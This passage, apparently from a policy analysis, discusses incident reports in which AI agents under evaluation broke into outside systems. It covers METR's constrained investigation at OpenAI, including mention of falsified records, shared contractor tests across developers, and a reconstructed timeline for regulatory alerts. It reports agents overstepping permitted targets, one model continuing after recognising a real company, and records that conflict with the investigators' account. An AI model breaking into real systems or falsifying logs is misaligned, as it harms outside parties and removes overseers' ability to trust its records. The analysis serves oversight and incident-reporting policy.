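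The two accounts of the falsified records are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's monitors may use different records from those METR saw, or OpenAI may mean that the agents' preparations remained visible. A regulator should ask for an explanation, because every other finding depends on the logs.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. They could not:

- run the internal model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too
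- search OpenAI's systems directly, though they could request data
- investigate the agents' training, OpenAI's safeguards or its response
- publish non-public information that OpenAI wanted to withhold, though they could describe the terms of their work

The investigators say that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. It made mistakes, and they worried that it described the agents too charitably.

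On their first two visits, the outside investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about gaps, OpenAI gave them more on the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the work had ended after the two days first planned, they would have seen less than a quarter of that total. An outside investigator should therefore be able to choose the sample.

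According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR could see every transcript and run the models, which would be better access than METR had at OpenAI.

### Similar reports from different companies

A search for "Irregular" would find all three of Anthropic's incidents, as well as Meta's, Google's and the separate OpenAI cases. Each developer could see only its own tests, so only Irregular could have seen the pattern across its clients.

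One of Anthropic's incidents and one of Google's may also be linked, because in both the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Irregular may have given both developers the same exercise, so Claude and Gemini could have broken into the same company. The public can't check, because nobody has named the companies. A regulator with both confidential reports could quickly compare the names and, if they matched, ask Irregular to remove the name from its tests.

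Shared tests would also allow a fairer comparison of models. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target, while Google says that Gemini stopped. An analyst could learn something about the models from that difference if both had the same exercise and instructions, but it might only reflect the effect of better instructions if Google's had defined the permitted targets more clearly.

### When a regulator could have sent an alert

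The dates below are a reconstruction, not a record of what any regulator did. It assumes that:

- the law requires a report within 72 hours whenever a developer discovers that an agent has broken into an outside system, even if nobody is hurt (SB 53 does not)
- the form has a field for the evaluation contractor
- an analyst reads each report on arrival and alerts the contractor's other clients on the next working day
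- those clients stop their tests until someone has checked the internet connection

| Scenario | Report due | Alert | What the alert could have preceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discovers its incidents on 24 July, as it did | 27 July | 28 July | Meta's and Google's disclosures, but no break-in known to have happened later |
| As above, but the regulator waits for a second developer, which learns of its case by 31 July | 3 August | 4 August | Meta's disclosure, by one day |
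| Anthropic detects its first incident within a day, by 1 May | 4 May | 5 May | Google's break-ins, if they came after 5 May; later incidents at Anthropic; perhaps Meta's |

Based on the real discovery dates, the best estimate for the date of the alert is 28 July. It would have added little by then, because Anthropic had told Irregular the day before and Irregular told the other affected developers in late July. Its main benefit would have been to inform a public authority of the cases weeks before Google confirmed its own.

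The third scenario is far more useful, and the only change is that Anthropic monitors its tests. The exact dates of Google's break-ins in May aren't public, but 26 of the month's 31 days came after the 5th, so the alert might have prevented some of them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates Anthropic's incidents between April and July, so the alert might have prevented some of those too. The date of Meta's incident is unclear, so we can't tell whether the alert would have come in time.

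The contractor field would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran that test itself, but a duty to report near misses might have. Under such a duty, OpenAI's report of what its team saw around 26 May would have been due on 29 May, and a regulator could have warned other developers on 1 June, almost six weeks before the intrusion. This assumes that the team understood the importance of what it had seen. There is some evidence that other developers would have acted on a warning. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and found all three of its incidents the next day.
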